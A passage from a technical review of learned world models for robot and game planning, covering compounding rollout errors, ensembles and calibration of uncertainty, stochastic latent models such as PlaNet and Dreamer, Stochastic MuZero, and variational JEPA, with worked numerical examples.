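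Factual errors can persist in the same way. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) inserted a false fact into the state of models that predict in words. The false fact persisted in a model that fed each predicted state into the next step, but its effect faded in a model that reasoned through the whole sequence without feeding states back.

### Shorter rollouts

The simplest remedy is to stop each prediction before its errors grow large. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, did this with model-based policy optimization (MBPO). The agent acts in the real environment and stores the states it visits. The program then picks stored states at random, rolls the model forward k steps from each, and trains the policy on the results. Because these branched rollouts can start anywhere along a real trajectory, even a task of 1,000 steps needs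 no long rollout.

Janner and colleagues' theory at first gave no reason to use a model. Let ε_π measure how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and let ε_m be the model's error on that data. Up to a common factor, each extra rollout step subtracts at most ε_π from their error bound but adds ε_m + 2ε_π, so the best rollout length is always zero. The added term is this large because the bound uses the worst possible model error on the states the new policy visits. They measured the error on such states and found that it rose more slowly as the policy changed when the model had more training data. If the bound instead uses ε_m', the model's error under the new policy, an extra step adds only ε_m', and using the model helps when ε_m' is smaller than ε_π.

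MBPO learned from less real experience than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best methods without a model. Its model was an ensemble of probabilistic networks, so its results are weak evidence about deterministic models, although branching can be used with either kind. MBPO fixes k in advance, whereas some later methods stop a rollout when the estimated uncertainty passes a threshold.

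Short rollouts can make a policy shortsighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an extreme case in which the policy learns to maximise only the immediate reward. MBPO counters this with a critic, a network that estimates future reward, but the critic's estimates can be wrong too.

Longer rollouts sometimes produce better policies. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, policies improved with rollout length over the range tested, possibly because longer rollouts more often reached the goal and earned a reward. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) makes long rollouts workable by rescaling the network's internal signals, which limits how far one predicted step can move the state. This limit prevents runaway errors but does not by itself make the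 predictions accurate. The method also uses an ensemble of 100 models.

### Training on longer predictions

Training can also use the model's own predictions as inputs. The model predicts several steps in a row, and the loss includes the error at each step. This exposes the model to the kind of input it will receive in a rollout.

Training a model on a multi-step loss is not always worthwhile. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed linear systems with plenty of data. When the model could observe the full state, ordinary one-step training gave the most accurate long predictions, and often better control than training the same model on a multi-step loss. When part of the state was hidden, using a separate predictor for each future step could do much better.

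Chaining one-step predictions can repeat a correction for sensor noise that should apply only once. Suppose a sensor measures a quantity that keeps 95% of its value at each step, on average, and 80% of the variance in the readings is real while the rest is noise. The best one-step prediction is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 times the current reading. Chaining ten of these predictions applies the noise correction ten times and gives 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 0.06 times the reading. The best ten-step prediction applies it once and gives 0.95¹⁰ × 0.8 ≈ 0.48 times the reading, which is what a model trained directly on the tenth step learns.

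Training large video models on long rollouts takes a lot of compute. A method that takes less stores past prediction errors and adds them to clean training images. According to *SurgVista* (2026), those errors come from other videos or older versions of the network, so they are a poor match for the current model's mistakes. *ABot-World-0* reports that some drift remains even after such training, partly because the model cannot attend to its entire history.

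### Predicting a whole trajectory at once

Another approach avoids feeding predictions back into the model. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions directly. A more recent system, Diffusion World Model, generates many future states and rewards in one pass. Zidan and colleagues report that it performed 44% better than one-step models on a set of simulated locomotion tasks.

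Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning*, rebuilt LeWM to predict ten steps at once. Each predicted state depends on the actions up to that point. The network's internal signals for earlier steps can influence those for later steps, but the network never takes a finished prediction as input. Both versions used the same image encoder. In the planning test, CEM chose a sequence of 50 actions and the agent carried it out without replanning.

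| Task | Mean squared error over 15 steps, LeWM | Same, ten steps at once | Success, LeWM | Success, ten steps at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.046 | 0.027 | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 0.185 | 0.095 | 28% | 29% |
| Two-Room | 0.271 | 0.116 | 50% | 55% |
| Reacher | 0.027 | 0.001 | 64% | 97% |

Prediction improved on every task, but halving the error on Push-T hardly changed the success rate. Removing the feedback was not enough by itself. An earlier parallel model without links between future steps had a larger error than LeWM on Reacher and succeeded only 35% of the time. The new model also started from LeWM's trained predictor and received further training, which may explain part of its lead.

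Beyond ten steps, the model has to restart from its own predictions, so its errors compound again. Feng and colleagues trained it for these restarts. Without that training, its average error over 30 steps on Push-T was 25% higher. The model also still predicts only one future. Because it is trained on squared error, it would predict the same single line for the randomly moving robot as a one-step model would.

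### Replanning, and when it comes too late

Drone tests by Rao and colleagues show how much replanning can limit compounding error. In predictions without feedback, the best model's position error was 1.43 m, compared with 8.80 m for a model that predicted the state directly. In real flights around a circle, the controller kept replanning from frequent observations, which made even the direct model usable. The drone's average distance from its intended path was 0.24 m with the best model and 0.39 m with the direct model.

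Replanning helps more on some tasks than others. With the ten-step model of Feng and colleagues, replanning after every five actions raised success on Push-T from 29% to 49% but left it at 55% on Two-Room. Fresh observations do not help a planner that makes the same mistake every time, as with the cup that either sticks or slides too far. Planning also takes time, and a robot cannot react to new observations faster than its planner can use them. With LeWM, one search over ten model steps took 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for the parallel version.

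Replanning can correct an error only if the agent notices it in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a lorry that is crossing the road. If the car can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop, so the planner must decide whether to brake when the car is still two seconds away from the lorry. The model predicts that the lorry will clear the road 0.3 seconds before the car arrives, so the planner drives on. If errors in the predicted clearing time are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, there is a 27% chance that the lorry will still be in the way. Later observations may reveal the mistake, but by then the car will be too close to stop.

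## How do ensembles and predicted distributions express uncertainty?

The planner that kept driving towards the crossing lorry had no estimate of how wrong its prediction might be. Two methods have shaped how learned world models estimate this error. PILCO, from 2011, bases the estimate on how far a new situation is from the training data. PETS, from 2018, compares the predictions of several neural networks.

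### PILCO and model bias

Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) designed PILCO to reduce what they called model bias, the built-in assumption that a learned model is accurate enough to plan with. Many different curves fit the same few observations. A program that picks one of them makes almost arbitrary predictions away from the data and treats them as certain.

PILCO uses a Gaussian process instead. This averages over all the curves that fit, giving more weight to the more plausible ones, and returns a mean and a variance for any input. It starts from a kernel, a formula for how similar the outputs should be at two inputs x and x':

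k(x, x') = α² exp(−(x − x')² / 2ℓ²).

Here α² is the variance before any data arrive, and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Let y be the list of observed outputs, K the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k* the kernel values between a new input and each training input, σ² the noise variance and I the identity matrix. At the new input, the process gives

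mean = k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,
variance = α² − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*.

Suppose α and ℓ are both 1 and there is a single noise-free observation, y. At a distance d from it, the mean is y exp(−d²/2) and the variance is 1 − exp(−d²). The variance is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and almost 1 at a distance of 3, where the mean is about 1% of y. Far from the data, the mean returns to its starting value of zero and the variance to its starting value of 1.

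PILCO trains a policy in a loop:

1. The robot applies random controls and records what happens.
2. The program fits a Gaussian process to the change in each state variable.
3. It predicts the distribution of states that a policy would produce. At each step, it replaces the exact distribution, which it can't compute, with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance.
4. It calculates the expected cost from these Gaussians and adjusts the policy to lower it.
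5. The robot runs the new policy once, and the program adds the results to its data and returns to step 2.

PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. Earlier methods that started from scratch needed at least ten times as much. In simulated tests in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015), the full method succeeded 94.52% of the time, while a version that kept only the mean and discarded the estimate of uncertainty never succeeded.

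The early data contained no states near the upright position. Far from its data, the mean-only version predicted with certainty that the state would not change. Its rollouts came nowhere near the target, so they provided no information about how to improve the policy. The full version predicted a wide spread of states, some of them close to the target. PILCO's cost levels off at 1 far from the target, so when the predicted mean is far away, such a spread lowers the expected cost. If the mean is three units from the target and the cost has a width of one unit, a prediction with no uncertainty has a cost of 0.99, while one with a standard deviation of 2 has an expected cost of 0.82. The policy therefore steers toward regions with little data, and the data it collects there improve the model.

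This task involved little randomness, so the benefit came from representing the uncertainty that results from limited data. Deisenroth and Rasmussen recommend probabilistic models when data are scarce, even if the world is deterministic.

PILCO did not scale well. The computation for each predicted step grows as n²E²D, where n is the number of recorded transitions, D the number of inputs and E the number of predicted variables, so doubling the data quadruples the computation. In the simulated cart-pole task, with ten transitions recorded a second, the program switched to an approximation that needed less computation after 300 transitions, or 30 seconds of experience. The kernel also assumes that the dynamics are smooth, which suits a swinging pole better than a foot hitting the ground.

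The Gaussian at each step can also fit poorly. Early in training on a double pendulum, the real trajectories split into several groups, and PILCO covered them all with one wide Gaussian. PILCO then learned a policy that kept the trajectories together, because a wide spread near the target raises the expected cost.

### PETS, step by step

Chua and colleagues wanted the same kind of caution from neural networks, which can handle far more data and abrupt changes such as contacts. PETS stands for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". It works like this:

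1. The robot acts at random for one trial.
2. The program makes five training sets by drawing transitions at random from the recorded data, with replacement, until each set is as large as the original. Each set contains about 63% of the distinct transitions, some of them more than once.
3. It trains one network on each set. Given a state and an action, a network outputs a mean and a variance for the change in every state variable.
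4. CEM proposes sequences of actions. For each sequence, the program makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by sampling from the Gaussian that one of the networks predicts.
5. The score of a sequence is its total reward, averaged over the 20 particles.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan and replans. After each trial, the program retrains the networks on all the data so far.

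The training loss is the Gaussian log-likelihood from the slippery-cup example, without its constant terms and summed over all transitions and state variables:

(μ − s')²/σ² + log σ².

If a prediction misses by 2, the loss is 4 with a predicted variance of σ² = 1, about 2.4 with σ² = 4 and about 3.0 with σ² = 16. The loss is higher when the predicted variance is either too small or too large for the error.

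PETS has two versions of step 4. In TS1, each particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every step. In TS∞, it keeps the same network for the whole rollout. Suppose that each of the five networks predicts a robot's motion with no randomness, but their predicted drifts are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 cm per step. After 25 steps, the TS∞ particles are at −50, −25, 0, 25 and 50 cm, with a standard deviation of 35 cm. In TS1, the drifts mostly cancel, and the standard deviation is only 7 cm.

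If the real drift is constant but unknown, TS∞ gives the right spread, and TS1 makes the planner far too confident. Methods that redraw the model at every step do so to save computation, according to *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020). PILCO has the same weakness as TS1. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that this can understate uncertainty, although their simulated predictions were not usually overconfident, perhaps because their Gaussian approximation tends to overstate uncertainty.

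On four simulated control tasks, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard method without a world model, in fewer than 100 trials. On one of these tasks, which uses a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, PPO needed 125 times as much experience as PETS. Chua and colleagues also found that the choice of model mattered more than how the particles moved between networks.

### Splitting the variance

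An ensemble of networks that each predict a variance can separate chance from lack of knowledge. If B members predict means μ_b and variances σ_b², and μ̄ is the average of the means, the total variance is

(1/B) Σ σ_b² + (1/B) Σ (μ_b − μ̄)².

The first term is the average amount of chance that the members predict, and the second is their disagreement about the mean. Take three members with means of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 and variances of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.10:

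- Chance: (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.10)/3 = 0.06.
- Lack of knowledge: the average mean is 1.4, so the variance of the means is (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.6²)/3 ≈ 0.187.
- Total: about 0.247.

About three quarters of the variance comes from disagreement, so more data on this action should make the prediction much more precise. Three members that all predicted a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.247 would give the same total variance, but more data would not reduce it. An agent that explores wherever the total variance is high could waste its trials on something like a coin toss, as Chua and colleagues point out.

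The same split works for whole rollouts if each particle uses the same network throughout. The variance among particles that share a network measures chance, and the variance between the networks' averages measures lack of knowledge. With 20 particles and five networks, each average is taken over only four particles, so the variance between averages also includes a quarter of the chance variance. A chance variance of 0.06 would add 0.015 to the apparent lack of knowledge.

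### Where ensembles mislead

The split is mathematically exact, but the numbers that go into it can be wrong. For example, the variance that each network predicts may be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, because the training loss constrains it only on recorded transitions. Chua and colleagues saw it collapse to zero or grow without limit on such inputs. They kept it between the lowest and highest values found on the training data, which prevents these extremes but doesn't make the estimate accurate. If the highest variance on the training data is 0.10, the model can't predict a higher one for an unfamiliar action whose squared error averages 4, so only disagreement between the networks can signal that the prediction is unreliable.

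Disagreement between networks doesn't reveal an error they share, and they tend to share errors when they all learn from the same mislabelled or incomplete recordings. Suppose each of five networks has an error with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. On average, the variance between their predictions is 0.8(1 − ρ), while the squared error of their average prediction is ρ + (1 − ρ)/5.

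| Correlation between errors | Variance between members | Squared error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

As the correlation between members' errors rises, the ensemble becomes less accurate but looks more certain. Adding members barely helps. At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of members would have a variance of 0.20 and a squared error of 0.80. Lu and colleagues measured correlations between about 0.7 and 1 in planners' scoring errors, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

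An ensemble of Gaussians also can't represent two separate futures if chance decides between them in a single step. For the slippery cup, all five members would predict 7 cm, give or take 4.6 cm. PETS can still produce separate futures over several steps, for example if small random differences send some particles to the left of an obstacle and others to the right. PILCO can't, because it merges all the predicted states into one Gaussian after each step.

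Finally, an ensemble of five networks needs about five times the memory and training of one, and the particles add computation during planning. In one test, Chua and colleagues used CEM to evaluate 2,500 action sequences per decision. With 20 particles for each sequence, this would take 50,000 predictions for every step of the horizon, compared with 2,500 for a point predictor.

### Calibration and how to test it

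A planner that relies on predicted probabilities needs a calibrated model, meaning that events to which the model gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. For a continuous quantity such as position, the simplest test is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's predicted intervals. On transitions that the model has not trained on, its 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the outcomes.

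Suppose a model predicts a standard deviation of 1 cm, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 cm. Its 90% intervals extend 1.645 cm to either side of the mean and contain only 59% of the outcomes. In a test of 100 independent transitions, a calibrated model's 90% intervals would usually contain between 84% and 96% of the outcomes, so even a test this small would reveal the problem. Repeating the count at many levels, from 10% to 90% for instance, and plotting the results against those levels gives a reliability curve, which is a diagonal line for a calibrated model.

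A model can be calibrated, with good coverage, and still be too vague to be useful. In the earlier example, the robot's grip always holds on empty cups and always fails on full ones, and three cups in ten are full. Forecasting a 70% chance that the grip will hold on every cup is calibrated, but it doesn't help tell the cups apart. Such forecasts lack what statisticians call sharpness, which means that the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

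A proper scoring rule measures both qualities at once. It is a penalty that a forecaster minimises, on average, by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is one example. If y is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, a forecast q earns a penalty of (q − y)². For an event with a true probability of p, the average penalty is

E[(q − y)²] = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q = p.

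| Forecast that the grip will hold | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for every cup | No | 0.27 |
| 70% for every cup | Yes | 0.21 |
| 100% for empty cups, 0% for full ones | Yes | 0 |

The PETS networks are also trained with a proper scoring rule, yet such networks are often miscalibrated. The rule favors accurate predicted distributions only for the data it scores, which is the training data. A flexible network can fit that data more closely than it fits new data, and it then learns a variance that is too small for new data.

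"Calibrated" also has a second meaning in this field. Curi and colleagues call a model calibrated if, with high probability, the true average outcome is within a fixed multiple of the predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean, for every state and action at once. A model with far too wide intervals meets this condition but fails a coverage test. Gaussian processes provably meet it under certain assumptions about the true dynamics. Neural networks generally don't unless they are corrected after training.

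### Correcting the probabilities before planning

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) adds such a correction to the planning loop. After each round of data collection, the method holds out some transitions and trains the model on the rest. It then compares the model's forecasts with the held-out transitions and learns a curve R that converts each predicted probability into the observed frequency. For the overconfident model above, outcomes fall below the predicted 95th percentile only 79% of the time, so R(0.95) = 0.79. The planner uses the corrected distribution, and the original model needs no retraining.

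They tested this on ordering perishable goods, using sales records for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A network forecast demand over the next five days. Each day, the planner compared 5,000 random sequences of orders, estimated the result of each from 300 samples, and carried out the first order of the best sequence. The penalty was one point for each spoiled unit and each unit of unmet demand. They compared the planner with a simple rule that stocked 1.5 times the expected demand.

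| | Corrected model | Original model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units spoiled | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Unmet demand | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total penalty | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

The correction lowered the penalty by 18% according to these figures, although the paper's text gives 14%. The original model led to little waste but many empty shelves, which suggests that its demand forecasts were too low. The method can shift a distribution as well as widen it, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better estimate of uncertainty.

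Malik and colleagues also corrected a version of PETS and tested it on three simulated control tasks. The corrected version did at least as well as the original on all three, and needed half as much experience on half-cheetah. They then tried the correction on a program that repeatedly chose the option with the highest plausible reward. It made no real difference on artificial data that fitted the program's assumptions, but on real census data that didn't fit them, it raised the reward from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200.

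Malik and colleagues argue that calibration matters more to a planner than sharpness, and prove that a policy has the same value in a calibrated model as in the real world. But the underlying result is about averages over many situations. If 70% of pulls succeed, a forecast of 70% for every cup gives the right success rate for a robot that pulls every cup, but the robot can't use it to decide which cups to leave alone. They also acknowledge that a miscalibrated model can lead to good decisions if it ranks the actions correctly.

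A planner can also move outside the conditions that were tested. The correction is based on actions the robot has carried out, but the planner may consider actions the robot has never tried. Repeating the correction after every trial reduces this gap because the new data include actions the planner chose.

A model can also be calibrated one step ahead but miscalibrated over a whole rollout. Suppose the five drifts in the earlier example, from −2 to 2 cm per step, are equally likely, and a one-step forecast correctly gives each a probability of 20%. If the rollout redraws the drift at every step, its 90% interval after 25 steps extends about 12 cm to either side of the start. But the robot's real drift stays the same throughout, so the robot ends up inside that interval only if the drift is zero, which happens one time in five. A model used for long plans therefore needs a coverage test at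 the full horizon.

### A walking robot and video models

Ensembles remain in use on robots, often in forms that need less computation. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) lists the paper under a later title that includes the phrase "uncertainty-aware robotic world model". The model has one recurrent network that summarises the last 32 observations, followed by five small output networks, instead of five separate full networks. Each output network predicts a mean and a variance for the next observation. The model trained on 6 million transitions in about an hour. That is 20,000 times the number at which PILCO switched to an approximation, and an exact PILCO prediction with that many transitions would take 400 million times as much computation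 as one at the switching point.

As rollouts grew longer, the disagreement among the five outputs rose along with the prediction error, while the predicted randomness stayed low. Li and colleagues used the disagreement to keep the policy away from actions whose outcomes the model predicted poorly. They then trained a walking policy entirely on data recorded from the real robot, without a physics simulator, and ran it on the robot.

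This is good evidence that disagreement can show where a model is weak, but it is not a test of calibration. Disagreement could rise and fall with the error and still be ten times too small. Li and colleagues handled the scale by tuning the weight given to disagreement, and they warn that other tasks may need different settings. The design also has two likely weaknesses. The five outputs depend on the same summary of the past, so any mistake in it affects all of them. Each step of a rollout also starts from the average of their predictions, so the rollout follows a single path and doesn't show how far apart the five would have drifted.

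Even a shared network may require too much computation for video models with billions of parameters. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) avoid ensembles by adding a smaller network, which takes the video model's internal signals as input and outputs a confidence for each small part of each encoded frame. The confidence is the probability that the part will differ from the real recording by no more than a chosen amount, ε. The smaller network learns from pairs of generated and real videos, using the Brier score or another proper scoring rule. A further step turns the confidences into a coloured map over the video.

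On held-out videos of a robot arm, the confidences were well calibrated. In one generated video, the arm picked up a carrot that appeared from nowhere, and the map marked that area as uncertain. Across the test videos, however, confidence correlated only weakly with error. The correlation was −0.37 for a version with a fixed ε and −0.17 for one that let the user choose ε, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation. Confidences can be well calibrated and still correlate weakly with error, as with the forecast of 70% for every cup.

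Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 runs on a real robot arm after changing the background, lighting, clutter, target object or the gripper's appearance. The maps still marked the parts of the videos that went wrong, although the method's theoretical guarantee covers only situations like those in the training data. None of these tests involved planning.

The confidences also don't show whether uncertainty comes from chance or lack of knowledge, or what the possible outcomes are. If a gripper may slip, the map can mark the cup as uncertain, but a planner that has to weigh both outcomes needs one video in which the cup moves and another in which it doesn't.

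## How do models with random latent states represent several futures?

If a grip may slip, a world model can produce both outcomes by drawing part of its latent state at random. A latent state is the model's internal summary of a situation, a list of numbers whose meaning comes from training rather than from a sensor. Each draw leads to one definite future, and another draw from the same starting point can lead to a different one.

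### A memory and a random part

The best-known design of this kind is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built it for PlaNet, a program that controls simulated robots from camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. Its latent state consists of a memory, h, of 200 numbers and a random part, s, of 30. At each step,

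hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),
sₜ ~ p(sₜ | hₜ).

The first line is an ordinary recurrent network, which always gives the same output for the same inputs. In the second line, the model computes a mean and a variance for each number in s and samples the number from the Gaussian they define. Other networks predict the image and the reward from h and s together.

A model that draws s from a Gaussian can still produce outcomes that don't follow a Gaussian, because a neural network turns s into the outcome. In the slippery cup example, s could be a single number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network can map values below −0.52 to a cup that stayed put and higher values to a cup that moved 10 cm. About 30% of draws fall below −0.52, so about 30% of sampled futures contain a slip, and hardly any show a cup that stopped at 7 cm.

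The RSSM includes the memory h because repeated sampling degrades stored information. Suppose a model without a memory stores a full cup as 1 and an empty cup as 0, and each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 25 steps the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, enough to make a full cup look empty 16% of the time. A network could in theory learn to add no noise to such values, but Hafner and colleagues warn that training may not find that solution. In the RSSM, each sampled s feeds into h, which can carry the cup's state unchanged through the rest of the rollout.

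### Training with the image and predicting without it

During training, the model produces s in two ways. An encoder, q(sₜ | hₜ, oₜ), uses the current image, oₜ. A second network, the prior, p(sₜ | hₜ), has to predict s from the memory alone, as it will during planning, when the future images do not exist yet. Training maximises

Σₜ { E[ln p(oₜ | hₜ, sₜ)] − E[KL(q(sₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(sₜ | hₜ))] },

where the averages run over states drawn from the encoder. The first term is high when h and s contain enough information to reconstruct the image, and a matching term does the same for the reward. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior's:

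KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q ln(q/p).

The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to the recorded images.

The KL term drives the prior towards the right odds. Suppose s has just two values, "moved" and "stuck", the cup moves 70% of the time, and the encoder is certain which value applies once it has the image. If the prior gives "moved" a probability of 0.7, the divergence is ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36 when the cup moves and ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20 when it sticks, for an average of 0.61. The average rises to 0.69 with a prior of 0.5 and to 0.93 with an overconfident prior of 0.95. It is lowest when the prior matches the true frequency, so the prior can learn the odds without anyone labelling the slips.

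This bound trains the prior only one step ahead. Hafner and colleagues also proposed latent overshooting, which compares predictions made several steps earlier with the state that the encoder infers when the image arrives. It improved several model designs, but the final version of PlaNet did not need it.

To choose an action, PlaNet infers the current state with the encoder and predicts later states with the prior. CEM rolls out 1,000 action sequences of 12 steps in each of ten rounds, or 120,000 predicted transitions per decision. The planner adds up the predicted rewards without generating images. On six simulated control tasks, PlaNet performed nearly as well as the best methods that lack a world model, using about 1/200 as much experience.

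PlaNet draws only one future for each action sequence, whereas PETS averages over 20 particles. Hafner and colleagues found one draw sufficient and preferred to use the computation to evaluate more sequences. However, a single draw can mislead the planner when outcomes depend on luck. In the earlier example, the gamble pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise loses 20, while the safe plan always gains 5. If half of the 1,000 sequences include the gamble, about 50 of those 500 will draw a win. CEM keeps the best 100 sequences, which are those 50 lucky gambles and 50 safe plans, so the gamble again makes up half of the next batch, and its share stays the same in later rounds. With 20 futures per sequence, only about 4% of the gambles would average more than 5, and their share of the batch would fall by more than half in every round.

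### From PlaNet to Dreamer 4

Huang notes in *VJEPA* that Dreamer extends PlaNet by training a policy on rollouts in the latent space, so the agent needs no search when it acts. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues released in 2023, replaces the Gaussians with categorical variables, each of which takes one value from a fixed list. The prior can then directly assign a probability of 0.7 to the cup moving and 0.3 to it slipping. With a Gaussian, the encoder has to fit a bell curve into the range above −0.52 whenever the cup moves, and part of the curve extends into the range that represents a slip.

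Dreamer 4 (2025) replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It produces the next encoded frame by refining random noise in a few steps. Different noise produces a different future, so the model no longer needs a separate random part, s.

### Chance events in a search tree

Programs for board games usually plan by building a tree of possible moves, and a tree needs separate outcomes to branch on. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which learns such outcomes from experience. It extends MuZero, a DeepMind program with a deterministic dynamics model. MuZero uses its latent state to predict rewards, promising moves and the value of a position without reconstructing the board.

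The puzzle *2048* shows why that is a handicap. The player slides all the tiles on a four-by-four board in one direction, and equal tiles that meet merge. The game then adds a tile to a random empty cell, either a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1 (Guei, 2022, *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*). With six empty cells, one slide has 12 possible results, but a deterministic tree has only one branch for it, so the search has to choose a single reply regardless of where the tile appears. If the tile is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, and the correct reply scores 10 and the wrong one 0, a player who sees where the tile lands before replying scores 10, while a plan with a fixed reply scores 5 on average.

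Stochastic MuZero splits each transition at the point where chance enters. The position after the player's slide but before the new tile appears is called the afterstate. The model handles a move in three steps:

1. From the state and the action, one network computes the afterstate. This step involves no chance.
2. A second network gives the afterstate a value and assigns a probability to each code in a fixed set. A code, c, stands for one thing that chance might do.
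3. A third network takes the afterstate and one code and computes the next state and the reward.

The program learns what the codes mean during training. An encoder receives the observations that followed a move and picks a code, and the network in step 2 learns to predict that code without seeing those observations, just as PlaNet's prior learns to predict s. The loss for this part of the model has three terms. The first compares the afterstate's value with the return that followed, the second compares the predicted probabilities with the chosen code, and the third pulls the encoder's raw output towards the code it picked. Because the next state has to predict rewards and values, training favours codes that separate outcomes with different consequences for play.

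The search tree alternates between decision nodes and chance nodes. At a decision node the program selects an action, and at a chance node it draws a code with the predicted probabilities. After many visits, the average at a chance node approaches

Σ p(c | afterstate) V(next state),

where the sum runs over the codes. For the gamble above, this is −8, so the program takes the sure 5. The action comes before the chance event in the tree, so no action can depend on an outcome that the player has not seen yet. That rules out the mistake of the planner that always chose the good box.

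### Results on 2048, backgammon and Go

Guei reports that Stochastic MuZero averaged about 510,000 points on *2048*. In a 2022 blog post, Schrittwieser reports that it strongly outperformed deterministic MuZero. Guei's program, which uses the game's exact rules in its search, averages 625,377 points, but the two programs also differ in many other ways.

For backgammon, the blog post compares Stochastic MuZero not with MuZero but with GNUbg Grandmaster, a program that examines several million positions per move. Stochastic MuZero played better while searching far fewer positions. In Go, which has no chance events, it was as strong as MuZero, so the added ability to model chance did not weaken its play. Only the *2048* result is therefore evidence that modelling chance works better than ignoring it.

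The learned codes match the amount of chance in each game. In backgammon, the model gave probability to 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, while in Go it settled on a single outcome. Related programs also use the idea. Guei combined Stochastic MuZero with a variant that needs fewer simulations per move, which greatly reduced the computation needed for training on *2048*. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes the same alternating tree in Stochastic AlphaZero.

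Researchers disagree about whether codes for chance can also handle hidden information. Schrittwieser argues that hidden cards may look like chance to the player, so one method can handle both. *SkyNet* (2026), which proposes a planner for games with hidden information, counts Stochastic MuZero among the methods that do not address it. The disagreement is partly about what the method must provide. A code can represent a hidden card when someone turns it over. But an opponent who has already seen the card will act on it, so a good player must also estimate what the opponent knows, and a probability for the next card does not provide that estimate.

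A model can treat an opponent's move as a chance event. The earlier paper *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* did this for chess. Its model learned discrete codes for the possible effects of an action, and its planner searched over actions and codes together. This method clearly beat a version of MuZero trained on the same kind of recorded games.

### A variational JEPA

Most JEPA world models, including V-JEPA 2, DINO-WM and LeWM, predict a single set of features for each future frame. Huang's VJEPA, short for variational JEPA and not to be confused with Meta's V-JEPA, where the V stands for video, predicts a distribution over those features instead. Write z for the encoded present, z′ for the encoded future, o′ for the future image and a for the action. Training minimises

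E[−ln p(z′ | z, a)] + β KL(q(z′ | o′) ‖ N(0, I)),

where a target encoder, q, turns the future image into a distribution over z′, and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards predictions that give the encoded future a high probability. The second keeps the encoded images spread out. Unlike PlaNet, VJEPA does not reconstruct images, so it has no need to model details that are hard to predict and irrelevant to the task.

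Any JEPA has to avoid collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same features, making prediction easy but useless. Huang proves that the best solution is never collapsed as long as the target encoder distinguishes at least some images. But the target encoder is a slowly updated copy of the main encoder, so this assumption excludes the case in which both collapse together.

Huang also extends certainty equivalence to features. For a one-step plan, the planner can use the most likely future if the prediction is a Gaussian whose spread does not depend on the action and the cost is quadratic. In other cases, Huang recommends averaging the cost over sampled futures. However, the paper's planning algorithm draws only one future for each action sequence and picks the sequence whose draw has the lowest cost. If the candidates included 20 gambles of the kind above, at least one draw would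 be a win 88% of the time, and the planner would choose that gamble.

VJEPA can represent only the distributions its predictor can output. A Gaussian predictor would put its peak between two separate futures, so Huang's later *MDN-VJEPA* uses a mixture. The experiment in *VJEPA* tests whether the model can ignore strong but irrelevant noise in a small linear system, and does not involve planning.

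### Sampling futures by flow matching

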